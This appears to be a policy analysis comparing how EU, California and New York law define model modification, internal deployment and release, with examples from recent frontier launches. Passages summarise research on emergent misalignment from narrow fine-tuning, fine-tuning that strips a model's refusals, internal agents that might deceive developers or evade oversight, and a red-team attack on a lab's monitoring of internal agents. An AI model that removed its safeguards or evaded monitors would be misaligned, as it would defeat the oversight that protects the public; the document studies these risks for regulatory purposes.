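Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) emphasises that the final threshold applies only to downstream actors. The original provider could double a model's training compute without creating a new model, while another firm that added 40% would normally become a provider.

The change to a relative threshold favours modifiers of very large models. Under the draft, the firm that used 5 × 10^24 FLOP would have become a provider whether or not it knew the original model's training compute.

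Dropping the rule on combined compute left a gap. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk, and another adds 2 × 10^24. The total of 1.1 × 10^25 is above that level, but the first company's own model is below it, and the second company isn't a provider on the one-third test because it added only 22% of the original compute. Hacker and Holweg, writing about the draft, supported the combined rule because it stopped companies from avoiding systemic-risk duties by splitting development between them. The Commission could still find that the second company had made a significant change, but compute alone would not give either company those duties.

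Successive changes raise a similar problem. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Commission has not specified whether a modifier must add its modifications together. A firm that adds 20% in March and another 20% in September exceeds the one-third threshold in total, but neither change exceeds it alone. If two firms make the changes, it is also unclear whether the second should compare its work with the first firm's version or with the original.

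The European Commission's *General FAQ* states the test more firmly than its guidelines do. According to the FAQ, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than one-third of the original compute. In the guidelines, one-third is only an indication, so a modification that used less compute but greatly increased systemic risk could still make its developer a provider. A firm that relied on the FAQ would reasonably conclude that staying below one-third kept it from becoming a provider.

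It can also be unclear who made the change. Many developers let customers upload training data and then fine-tune the model for them, without handing over the weights. The Commission would decide such cases individually, and control over the weights may be an important factor. The software firm would be a downstream modifier if it downloaded the Californian company's model and trained it on insurance claims. But if it uploaded the claims to the Californian company's service instead, the training might count as the Californian company's own work on its existing model.

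### "Substantially modified" in California and New York

The American rules apply mainly to the case the Commission excludes, where the original developer changes its own model. Under California's *SB 53*, Model 5 would need a new transparency report if the extra reinforcement learning made it a substantially modified version of Model 4, even though the EU would treat the two as the same model.

California's statute sets no threshold like one-third and leaves large developers to describe their own test in their frameworks, as does New York's amended RAISE Act. In California, that description falls under revisiting and updating the framework, one of ten topics Mayer Brown (2025) lists for these documents.

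Developers can therefore choose different tests. Suppose one company treats any addition of more than one-third of a model's compute as substantial, while another adapts Anthropic's trigger for a new assessment, a fourfold increase in effective compute. Each company then uses reinforcement learning to take a model from 1.0 × 10^26 to 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, with no improvement in method. Only the first company has to report the change, though both have followed their published frameworks. A reader who compared their reports might think the second company had changed nothing.

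The approach has an advantage over a fixed figure, because a developer can include changes that use almost no compute, such as giving a model new tools or weakening its refusals. The developer can also revise its test as methods change. But it has an interest in a test that produces few reports.

Neither state has a clear rule for the software firm. California counts the original run and the developer's own changes to a preceding model. If the firm has to count the original run, even a short fine-tuning run on insurance claims would produce a frontier model. If it counts only its own work, it would almost never reach 10^26 operations. Under the European test, the firm at least has a number to compare with its records.

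Other laws use almost the same words for systems. An older Californian law, summarised in SB 53, requires developers to publish information about training data before releasing a "substantial modification" to a generative AI system or service. In the EU's AI Act, a substantial modification is a change to a high-risk system that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

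Pacchiardi and colleagues observe that this European definition would not work well for general-purpose models, because such models have no single intended purpose. For systems, purpose can matter more than any technical change. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) warns that moving a system into a high-risk area can bring it under stricter rules. If the insurer began using its claims tool to decide who could buy life insurance, it could become the provider of a high-risk system even if no one had changed the model's parameters.

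### Small training runs with wide effects

Compute thresholds are based on the assumption that larger training runs change a model more. Experiments on emergent misalignment have cast doubt on this since 2025. In these experiments, researchers fine-tune a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful advice in one field, and find that it also behaves badly on unrelated subjects.

Such runs can be tiny compared with pre-training. Ten million tokens would be a generous estimate for a narrow dataset. For a model pre-trained on 17 trillion tokens, that is less than one-millionth of the original training, and the European threshold is more than 500,000 times higher.

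*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), one of the broader comparisons, uses the same training and testing procedure for eight open-weight models and thirteen fine-tuning datasets. The researchers measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour in each model before and after fine-tuning, counting only behaviour outside the subject of the training data. They also trained models on matched harmless data to separate the effect of the bad examples from that of fine-tuning itself. Two models could have the same overall rate of misalignment and still misbehave in quite different ways. A regulator who set a limit on that rate would treat them as equally changed.

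*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that the broad misalignment caused by narrow fine-tuning varied from one test question to another. The model's internal activity when it read the questions, before any narrow fine-tuning, partly predicted this variation. This suggests that the original developer might be able to foresee some of the misalignment, although it would still need to know what data the modifier planned to use.

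Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, are more sceptical. They trained models through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment and reproduced the original effect, but its strength depended heavily on superficial features of the datasets. Earlier work had found that a little good data could quickly repair a misaligned model, but most of this rapid recovery disappeared once Rao and colleagues controlled for response length. The internal changes that earlier researchers had linked to misalignment also did not consistently match the model's behaviour.

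Rao and colleagues' results make it hard to justify treating every small fine-tuning run as dangerous, but they do not make compute a good measure of change. If something as minor as answer length can alter the outcome, two runs that use the same compute may have very different effects, and a regulator would learn little from the compute total.

A better defence of the threshold is that the Commission asks about generality, capabilities and systemic risk, and a model that gives more hostile answers has not necessarily changed in any of these. Adding abilities usually takes much more training than removing them, as Pacchiardi and colleagues point out, so compute may be a reasonable guide to new skills. But it is a poor guide to the loss of safeguards. If a model can already help someone make a pathogen but refuses to, a short training run that stops it from refusing could greatly increase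 the risk without adding any ability.

### Why the Commission kept a simple test

The Commission acknowledges that compute is an imperfect proxy. It chose compute because many companies have to work out whether they are providers, and most can estimate a single number without expensive testing. It also wanted to avoid treating most firms that adapt models as providers. Few modifications currently pass the threshold, but the Commission expects more to pass it as companies spend more on further training.

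The guidelines also connect the one-third threshold to particular duties. A modification of that size probably uses a lot of data, which matters for copyright and for the public summary of training content. The Commission argues that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a modification will affect systemic risk, so the modifier should assess it. This is persuasive for large modifications, but the experiments on small runs suggest that the original provider may not foresee the effects of small modifications either, and below the threshold the modifier normally has no duty to look for them.

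The Commission chose one-third based on what it expects, and the guidelines cite no experiment supporting the figure. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose a way to check such figures. Researchers would apply one method, such as storing parameters at 8, 6 or 4 bits of precision, to several models and measure how much each model's behaviour changed. They would adopt a threshold only if the size of the modification predicted the change in behaviour. This example also shows a limit of the European test, because reducing precision can change a model's behaviour without further training.

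Pacchiardi and colleagues would prefer to measure behaviour directly where possible. One method scores the original and the modified model in four areas of ability and adds up the differences:

distance = |o₁ − m₁| + |o₂ − m₂| + |o₃ − m₃| + |o₄ − m₄|,

where o is the original model's score and m the modified model's. If one firm raises a score by 0.4 and a second firm raises it by another 0.4, the total distance is 0.8. A threshold of 0.6 would cover the combined change even though neither firm reached it alone. The total would be smaller if the second firm reversed the first firm's change, which is sensible, because the model would have returned to where it started.

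Another method compares the two models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions. Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement that their accuracy would produce by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

With observed agreement of 0.85 and expected agreement of 0.60, the similarity is 0.25 / 0.40 = 0.625. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than two independent models would show. The result depends heavily on which questions the tester chooses.

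Pacchiardi and colleagues favour the ability scores because the law defines general-purpose models by the range of tasks they can do. Those scores could easily miss emergent misalignment, since a model may keep all its abilities but become more likely to use them harmfully. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise this possibility but leave it for later work. They also leave the threshold to policymakers, who would still have to draw an arbitrary line even with measurements of behaviour.

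Hacker and Holweg would keep a compute threshold and add "consequence scanning", a structured check for serious new risks. Fine-tuning on ordinary industrial data would usually pass, but fine-tuning on hate speech would make the modifier a provider however little compute it used. The check would also cover changes outside the model's parameters, such as connecting the model to documents from a nuclear regulator. The proposal addresses the weakness the experiments exposed, but it requires small firms to make judgements for which they may lack the expertise. It would also make some firms responsible as model providers when they had changed only the surrounding system.

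One of their practical suggestions would help under any of these tests. If the provider keeps a copy of the original model, an investigator can give it the same request that produced a harmful answer from the modified version. If only the modified version gives harmful answers over repeated trials, the modification is the likely cause. Anyone can run this comparison on an open-weight model, but for a model behind an interface it depends on the provider keeping old versions available.

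## Deployment, including use inside the developer's own company

Many of a developer's duties begin when it deploys a model. To an engineer, deployment happens when software goes into operation, whoever uses it. Under California and New York law, a company deploys a model only when it lets an outsider use it. The EU's AI Act doesn't define "deployment" and ties its duties to two other events. These approaches differ most when a company's own staff are using a model that isn't available to anyone else. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) cites METR's estimate that the best internal models are on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

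### The competing definitions

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, use a definition close to the engineering one. They call a system internally deployed when it is functioning, performing tasks and generating value inside the organisation that built it. By that standard, as under ISO/IEC 5338, the Californian company deployed its new model in February. The exact date could be hard to establish, because staff can gradually move from trying a model out to relying on it.

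California's SB 53, as archived by AGORA, defines deployment as supplying a frontier model to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, but it does not define "third party". Elsewhere the statute lists use and deployment separately ("development, storage, use, or deployment"), which confirms that a company's own use is not deployment.

New York's amended RAISE Act defines "deploy" the same way (New York State Assembly, 2026). The word mattered more in the version the governor signed in December 2025. Under that version, a large developer needed a written safety protocol before deploying a frontier model and could not deploy one that would create an unreasonable risk, according to Orrick's *New York enacts landmark AI transparency law* (2026). The amendment repealed those provisions, and a large developer must now publish a safety framework whether or not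 it deploys anything.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025, would instead define deploying as releasing a system or giving access to it "outside the custody of the developer". A contractor who used a model only on the developer's own computers would probably be a third party under California law, but the model might never have left the developer's custody.

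The EU AI Act distinguishes placing on the market from putting into service. A provider places a model or system on the market when it first makes it available on the Union market, which means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. A provider puts a system into service when it supplies the system for first use, either to a deployer or "for own use in the Union". Under the Act, only systems can be put into service, so the provider of a general-purpose model owes the duties that apply to models only once the model counts as placed on the market.

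### Why an EU deployer may deploy nothing in California

Suppose some of the Californian company's staff in Dublin start using the model in February through an internal coding agent. EU law treats whoever uses a system as its deployer, so the company would probably be both the provider and the deployer of that agent in the EU, even though it had deployed nothing under California's law.

If the fifty outside firms that get access in April use the model mainly for their own work, the company has deployed it at that point under California law. Under EU law, the deployers are the firms that use the model in the EU.

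Lawyers sometimes mix the two senses. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that companies that only "deploy" other developers' models fall outside New York's Act, although the Act itself defines deploying as supplying a model to others. The confusion is harmless here because the Act covers only companies that train frontier models. But a contract that made "the deployer" responsible for monitoring a model could assign the job to either the company supplying the model or the company using it.

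### What makes a deployment internal

Researchers also disagree about the word "internal". *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". By this definition, the Californian company's internal deployment ended in April, even if its engineers kept using the model as before.

In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) define an internally deployed model as one that performs "privileged tasks", even if people outside the company can use it too. Privileged tasks shape the developer's own research or infrastructure, and include writing training code, generating training data and evaluating other models. The engineers' use would therefore still count after the public launch in June, but a sales department's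 use would not if it only drafted letters with the model. For a model that only its developer can use, they prefer the term "unreleased model".

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "internal use" for unreleased models and for internal versions of public models that have greater capabilities, wider access or fewer safety filters. The term includes the use of "helpful-only" models, which developers train to comply with almost any request and use for research and testing.

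The definition based on privileged tasks fits the main worry better than the one based on exclusivity, because a model that can alter its successor's training is risky whether or not the public can also use it. But exclusivity is easier for an outsider to check, since product launches are public and the tasks engineers give a model are not.

Stix and colleagues also reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the EU. They found that in most of them "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release, and that some definitions expressly included internal use. But they were considering what the words could mean under particular interpretations, and a regulator that relied on one might lose in court. The review was published in April 2025, five months before California enacted a definition that excludes internal use.

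### Whether the EU's AI Act covers internal use

The Act does not clearly state whether it applies to models and systems that a company uses only internally. Pistillo sets out the arguments on both sides. The case for covering internal systems runs as follows:

1. A company that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name is a provider, wherever it is based.
2. Putting into service includes supplying a system for the provider's own use in the Union. The Act does not define "supply", but other EU product laws treat it as making something available.
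3. The definition of an AI system does not depend on whether the users are staff or customers.
4. A company that makes a coding agent available to its staff in Dublin has therefore put it into service.

This argument is weakest on the word "supply", which normally involves two parties. Yet the words "own use" would have little purpose if a company could never supply itself. The Act could also apply because the company's Dublin office uses the agent, which could make that office a deployer. Even if only staff in California used the agent, the Act could apply when they sent its research results to colleagues in Dublin who used them, because the Act covers foreign systems whose output people use in the Union.

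Bringing a coding agent within the Act would do little by itself, because the heaviest duties on systems are for high-risk uses. The duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply to models, and it is harder to argue that the Act covers internal models. Its scope clause mentions general-purpose models only in connection with placing them on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

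Pistillo's main answer relies on recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble:

1. Staff rarely use a bare model. To write and run code, for instance, it needs an interface, tools and permissions, which make it part of a system.
2. A company that gives this system to staff in the Union puts it into service.
3. Under recital 97, a provider's own model "should be considered to be placed on the market" once the provider has built it into its own system and put that system into service.
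4. The duties on general-purpose models therefore apply.

A serious objection is that, under the same recital, the duties on models should "in any case" not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to supplying a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo quotes this exception in a footnote but does not account for it in his conclusion. The exception would probably cover an assistant that summarises staff meetings. A tool that ranks job applicants would not qualify, because it affects their rights. A coding agent that writes much of the company's public chatbot may well be essential to a product. An agent that does research for a future model is harder to classify, because the product doesn't exist yet.

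A recital can help to interpret the law but cannot override it, and someone who supports coverage might use this rule to dismiss the exception. Pistillo uses it against another recital, which seems to exempt any model used for scientific research. But the statement that an integrated model counts as placed on the market, in the sentence before the exception, is also only in a recital. A lawyer who dismisses the exception for that reason cannot then rest the whole case for coverage on that statement.

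A second argument avoids this difficulty by reading "placing on the market" broadly. The European Commission's guide to product law describes commercial activity as supplying goods in a business-related context, and an EU regulation on deforestation extends the term to use in a trader's own business. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models also list a model "used for internal processes" as an example of placing on the market. Pistillo accepts that this reading strains the phrase's ordinary meaning and would remove most of the difference between the Act's two events.

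The Act's purpose also suggests that it covers general-purpose models used internally. If it covered internal systems but not the general-purpose models inside them, it would regulate a company's weaker internal tools and miss its most capable ones. That would be odd, though lawmakers may have wanted lighter rules for models.

The argument matters most for models that never reach the market. When a signatory to the Code of Practice plans to sell a model with systemic risk in the EU, the Code already expects it to assess that risk throughout the life cycle, including before launch.

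Other researchers' support for coverage adds little independent evidence, because Pistillo co-wrote the report by Stix and colleagues, and Kwon and Casper draw on an earlier version of his analysis for their reading of the Act.

### The research exemptions

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model or system before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Pistillo reads this as covering only work done before any deployment, internal or external, so it would not exempt everything that happens inside a laboratory. If staff access in February put the system into service, the exclusion for that system ended then. The company could answer that staff were still testing it, and many of them probably were. Article 2(8) therefore cannot settle whether the Act covers internal use, because when the exclusion ends depends on whether internal use counts as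 putting a system into service.

Article 2(6) exempts a model or system if a company built it specially for scientific research and development and uses it for nothing else. Those conditions should rule out a general-purpose model that also writes product code or later goes on sale. The preamble adds that product-oriented research is not exempt once the resulting system is in service.

The Act does not explain how scientific research differs from product-oriented research. Pistillo borrows a distinction from the EU's chemicals regulation, in which scientific research takes place under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product research aims to develop a product or process and can run at full production scale. Under this distinction, the exemption would cover a small model that researchers train to deceive so that they can study deception, but not an agent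 that makes training runs cheaper.

Neither scale nor purpose is a perfect test for scientific research. The Large Hadron Collider is scientific research on an enormous scale, and the EU's data protection regulation counts technological development and privately funded work as scientific research. Purpose can also be uncertain, because an experiment on how models learn may later provide the design for a commercial model. Still, the research exemption would be hard to apply to a company's main coding agent, which has an obvious commercial use from its first day.

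### How California regulates internal use without calling it deployment

California's narrow definition of "deploy" excludes internal use, but SB 53 still regulates it because several of the law's duties do not depend on that word. A large developer's framework must cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must also describe how the company protects the weights of unreleased models. The developer must send summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

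Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report critical safety incidents, including those that come from internal use, usually within 15 days of discovery. New York has similar rules but sets a 72-hour deadline. Its regulator must agree to any schedule for the summaries other than a quarterly one.

The Californian company therefore did not have to publish a transparency report in February, but its framework should already have covered use by its own staff. The narrow definition mainly affects who learns about the model, because a transparency report is public, while the summaries are confidential and exempt from California's public records law.

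A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less does not have to produce a framework or summaries, so the state may learn about its internal models only after an incident. Large developers must summarise "any assessment", but their own frameworks largely determine which assessments take place.

Kwon and Casper describe three gaps in American and European rules, including one of scope. Both state laws require a review before a large developer uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither specifies whether "extensively" refers to the number of staff, the hours of use or how much the company relies on the results. The federal bill would require developers to hand over code, data and weights on request. Its main sanction is a ban on deployment, which would have little effect on a company that planned to keep its model in-house.

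Scheduled checks also suit finished products better than systems that change every day. Suppose a company assesses an internal agent in January, then fine-tunes it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the agent may be able to do much more, even if no single change was large enough to meet the company's own test for a new disclosure. The quarterly summary would come later, and it need not include the underlying results.

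Regulators still lack information about models used only inside a company, because outsiders can't test them or complain about them as they can with public models. Regulators may have no power to demand information until they know that a model is covered, and they may need that information to find out whether it is. New York requires large developers to register and renew every two years, but registration identifies only the companies, not the models they use internally. Identifying the companies is probably a small problem in practice, because few can afford a training run of 10^26 operations and most of those are well known. Identifying the models they use internally is a more serious problem.

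### Hard cases

The table applies the definitions to five kinds of access. The EU column follows Pistillo's reading, which no regulator is bound to accept.

| Case | In operation, as engineers use the term? | Deployed in California and New York? | Covered by the EU's AI Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff use a coding agent | Yes | No, but a large developer's duties on internal use apply | Arguably, if staff use it in the Union; the model's position depends on recital 97 |
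| A contractor tests the model before launch | No | No, if testing is the main purpose | Probably not yet, because pre-launch testing is excluded |
| An affiliate uses the model in its own business | Yes | Unclear, because "third party" is undefined | Probably, if it uses the model in the Union |
| A government agency gets a preview | Only if it uses the model for its work | No for evaluation; probably yes for ordinary work | Probably not for testing; probably yes if an EU authority starts using it |
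| An internal agent acts on outside websites | Yes | Probably not, because no outsider has access to the model | Arguably, if staff run it in the Union or people there use its output |

California's exception depends on the main purpose of the access. A contractor that has tested the model for a month can keep testing it without triggering a transparency report. If the contractor starts using the same account to write software for other clients, the purpose has changed, and the developer may have deployed the model without noticing. The change might appear in access logs, but the statute does not require anyone to check them.

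It is unclear whether an affiliate's use of a model counts as deployment to a third party or as internal use. SB 53 defines an affiliate as a person that controls the developer, is under its control, or shares a controlling owner with it, and uses the term to add up group revenue when deciding which developers are large. A sister company is a separate legal person, which suggests that it is a third party. But the law already treats the group as one business for revenue, and the developer might reasonably regard use within the group as internal. A large developer would have to publish a transparency report if the affiliate is a third party, or cover the affiliate's use in its confidential summaries if it is not. However, a company could take one position on deployment and the opposite one on internal use, and so report the affiliate's use nowhere.

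New York's definition of "deploy" refers to a third party, not a "person", and a government agency is a third party in ordinary English. A company might still argue that giving a model to an agency is not deployment, because New York defines a "person" as an individual or a nongovernmental body. The purpose of a government preview matters more than this wording. An agency that spends two weeks testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks is evaluating it. If the agency keeps the model afterwards to search its own networks for flaws, the developer has probably deployed it.

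An internal agent that books travel, posts messages or tests other companies' software can affect people who never agreed to deal with it. California's definition of deployment probably doesn't apply, because those people can't use, modify or copy the model. The state's incident reporting rules may not apply either. If the agent broke into a website and nobody was hurt, the break-in would generally be reportable only if it caused harm on a catastrophic scale, or if the agent had deceived its developer to get round controls in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The EU's concern with output and people's rights fits this case better, since an agent that acts on strangers' accounts is hard to describe as a purely internal process.

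### Reports that depend on risk

Delaney and colleagues propose a reporting standard that would work under the Californian, New York and EU rules. Its main trigger is a change in risk, so it depends less on deciding when deployment began. A developer would ask three questions:

1. Does the internal system pose a higher risk than any system the developer has released? It might be more capable, have fewer safeguards, or have been trained in a new way that makes misaligned behaviour harder to rule out.
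2. Has anything undermined the last safety case, the structured argument that the system is acceptably safe? If so, the developer would send the regulator an update within 14 days, with a full report for a major change and a shorter one for a partial change.
3. Have three months passed since the last report? If so, a new one is due even without a major change.

In each safety case, the developer would examine whether the model has the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm. For a coding agent, means could include hacking skills, and evidence of motive could come from tests in which the agent believes nobody is watching. Opportunity would depend on the agent's permissions and on how well the company monitors it. The developer would ask the same questions about employees who might misuse or steal a model, and put the answers in a confidential annex because details of security checks could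 help a thief.

This would handle the agent that changed throughout February better than a fixed schedule alone. New tools give the agent more opportunity to do harm, so the company would have to reconsider its safety case before the quarter ended. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before its announcement, and a report would have been due in that time.

However, the first question has a weakness. Suppose a company releases a model and then gives an unchanged copy, with the same safeguards, permission to edit the training code for its successor. None of the three examples of higher risk clearly covers this, although Delaney and colleagues include "expanded access" in their definition of internal use. Charnock and colleagues would cover this case by requiring a report on any new privileged task, even if the developer believes its existing safety case covers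 the risk. They would require reports after any significant change in internal use or every 90 days, whichever came sooner.

Delaney and colleagues would also let a developer argue that internal use adds little risk beyond what public AI systems already pose. That standard would weaken if several companies released more dangerous models, because a riskier internal model would then be easier to justify.

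Charnock and colleagues are more specific about what the reports should contain. Their priorities include the safeguards on internal models, how far those models' abilities differ from those of public models, and the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews. The last figure would be useful to a regulator whether the company called the model deployed, released or experimental.

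Both proposals rely on the developer to describe its own systems accurately, and outside checks can find problems the developer missed. Charnock and colleagues report that a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI later gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the first assessment of internal deployment to cover several companies.

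## Release, limited access and withdrawal

California's transparency reports must give a model's release date, but people use "release" for at least four events. A company may announce a model, give selected users access to it, open it to everyone through a website or programming interface, or publish its weights for download. These events can fall on the same day or months apart, and companies never publish the weights of many models. A company has less control over a model as it widens access.

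### Release as a range

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, replaced the usual choice between open and closed with six levels of access. At the fully closed level, only the developer can use a system, and outsiders may not know it exists. Google's image generator Imagen was at this level, although the public had heard of it. The next four levels are staged release, hosted access through a chat window or similar page, access through a programming interface (API), and downloadable models. A fully open release also includes the training data and every other component.

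Staged release fits awkwardly in this list because it describes a schedule, while the other levels describe what outsiders can do. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, and Solaiman notes that the model might count as downloadable today. She treats choosing who gets access as a separate decision, since a developer can limit hosted, API or downloadable access to approved users. In 2022 Stability AI offered hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion before publishing the weights, but somebody leaked the weights after 12 days, which ended the staged release early.

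The Partnership on AI's guidance defines four release types, and the group's announcement described such definitions as "previously lacking consensus". Open access means publishing at least the weights. Restricted access means supplying the model only through an API or hosted service. Closed development limits access to staff and a few outside testers. A research release shares a demonstration or technique that would need much more work before commercial use. Because this last type depends on purpose as well as access, a downloadable demonstration could fit two types. For a phased launch, Partnership on AI tells providers to pick the current stage and return to the guidance as plans progress.

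The labels vary even within the guidance. A 2024 Partnership on AI checklist is headed "Closed Development", but its companion checklists link to it as "Closed Deployment" and describe it as covering models built into products without a public release. A company with an unreleased model in a live product would therefore find its situation described in those links but not in the definition.

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release, which makes a component available, from access, which depends on whether people have the hardware, software and skills to use it. Anyone can download Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but running it takes at least eight specialised chips costing about $200,000, and twelve for its longest inputs. GPT-4's weights are private, but customers could use the model for $10 per million input tokens, so it was accessible to far more people.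 For a regulator worried about casual misuse, the launch of a chat interface may matter more than the publication of a very large model's weights, although only publishing the weights is irreversible.

### Open source and open weight

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone may download. "Open source" comes from software, where it means anyone may read, use, change and share the code. Parameters are a poor equivalent of source code because they result from training code and data that the developer may keep private.

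The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. It requires developers to release the parameters, the code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. They need not publish all the data. Solaiman's "fully open" level is stricter because it includes the dataset. Most open-weight models meet neither standard.

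The EU uses a third test to decide which providers of open-source general-purpose models can avoid some documentation duties under the AI Act. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* lists the conditions: a free and open-source licence, no monetisation, and public information on the model's architecture, parameters and usage. Training code is not on that list, so a model could qualify in the EU and still not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

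Licence terms that prohibit harmful uses also conflict with open-source norms, which don't restrict how people use software. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* suggests such terms in its checklist for open models, but acknowledges the conflict. The Open Source Initiative requires that people be allowed to use an open-source system for any purpose, so a developer that bans using its model for cyberattacks may lose the right to call it open source.

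### Claude Mythos Preview

With Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic separated steps that developers often take together. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company expected from early in training that the model would be unusually capable. For the first time, it held a 24-hour alignment review before giving staff wide access to a model, to check that the model would not damage internal systems. Staff received an early version on 24 February 2026.

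The model proved able to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. On 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, Anthropic published the system card and announced that it would not make the model generally available. It had offered access to organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only. Outside groups, including government bodies, had also tested the model.

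Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to general users on 9 June. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, according to the company's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*.

| Step | Deployed in California? | Placed on the EU market? | Solaiman's level | Partnership on AI's type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff use Mythos Preview, February | No | Only on a broad reading | Fully closed | Closed development |
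| Partners use Mythos Preview, April | Probably, because they use it for their own security work | Probably, if any partner is in the Union | Hosted or API access, for selected users | Restricted API and hosted access |
| The public uses Fable 5, June | Yes | Yes, if customers in the Union can use it | Hosted or API access, for the public | Restricted API and hosted access |

The Partnership on AI's release types do not distinguish the April step from the June one. Both models count as restricted because they ran behind a controlled interface, even though far more people could use one than the other.

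Anthropic's own wording varies too. It wrote of "deploying" the model internally, which would not count as deployment under California's law. It also described both a decision not to release the model for general availability and a decision to release it to a small number of partners. Those statements are compatible if the qualifiers are kept. But Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires a published discussion of risk if the company releases a "significantly more capable" model, and the passage Anthropic quotes has no such qualifier. The company published the discussion in April, but the quoted rule would not have required one if Anthropic had decided that partner access was not a release.

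It is unclear whether Mythos Preview and Fable 5, launched in June, are one model or two, because "same class" describes only their ability. If both came from one large pre-training run, the European Commission's guidelines would treat them as a single model, which probably reached the market in April. If Fable 5 had its own run, it was a new model in June, and Mythos Preview never had a general release.

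### GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 because the US government asked it to. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, made the request while the administration was working out how to test new models. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The Information reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the limited launch was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible.

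On 26 June, OpenAI gave about 20 companies a limited preview of GPT-5.6 and told the government who they were (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). Thirteen days later, it made the model broadly available (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026). Both headlines use "releases", and each is correct in its own sense, so a transparency report could give either date as the release date.

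The preview was a deployment in California only if the 20 companies were not mainly testing the model. The same condition applied to the access that fifty firms received in April in the earlier example. OpenAI objected to making such limited-access arrangements permanent. In a statement quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, it argued that they keep the best tools from users, including those who defend against cyberattacks.

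An executive order signed that month also depends on what "release" means. Fortune (2026) describes a planned voluntary scheme in which companies would give the government early access to powerful models for up to 30 days before "broader release". "Broader" allows for a small preview first, but a developer that expands access from 20 customers to 200, and then to 20,000, could reasonably ask which expansion the government means.

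Moonshot, a Chinese developer, launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published its weights on 4 November. The Next Web's October headline was *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, although nobody could download the model yet. Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%. Changing the training data made sense because Moonshot could not rely on filters once the weights were public.

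Moonshot could have switched the model off at any time in those 12 days, but not from 4 November onwards. Yet the legal definitions give that date little importance. Under EU law, Moonshot may already have placed the model on the market in October. The Californian company could probably publish its model's weights a year after the public launch without a new transparency report, because publication doesn't modify the model. OpenAI's safety framework handles this better because it can require a new assessment when weights are published.

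### Google's "experimental" Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" release on 25 March 2025. Paying subscribers got it first, and four days later Google began offering it to all free users of the Gemini app, as 9to5Google reported. Google did not publish a model card, the document in which it normally reports safety tests. Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Gemini, said this was because the release was experimental. According to TIME, she said Google had already run safety tests and would publish the card at the production launch, after collecting feedback and improving the model.

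Critics thought the card was already overdue. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, point to Google's 2023 promise at the White House to publish reports for major public releases that went beyond the state of the art. At the 2024 Seoul summit, Google also committed to disclose its models' capabilities and be open about its risk assessments. None of these promises set a deadline, as Nolan and Kahn describe them.

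The card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the launch. It was late if release means public access, but early if release means the production launch, because Google still described the model as a preview. A longer account of the safety evaluations followed on 28 April. OpenAI had also taken 22 days to publish a safety report for Deep Research, a tool it launched that February.

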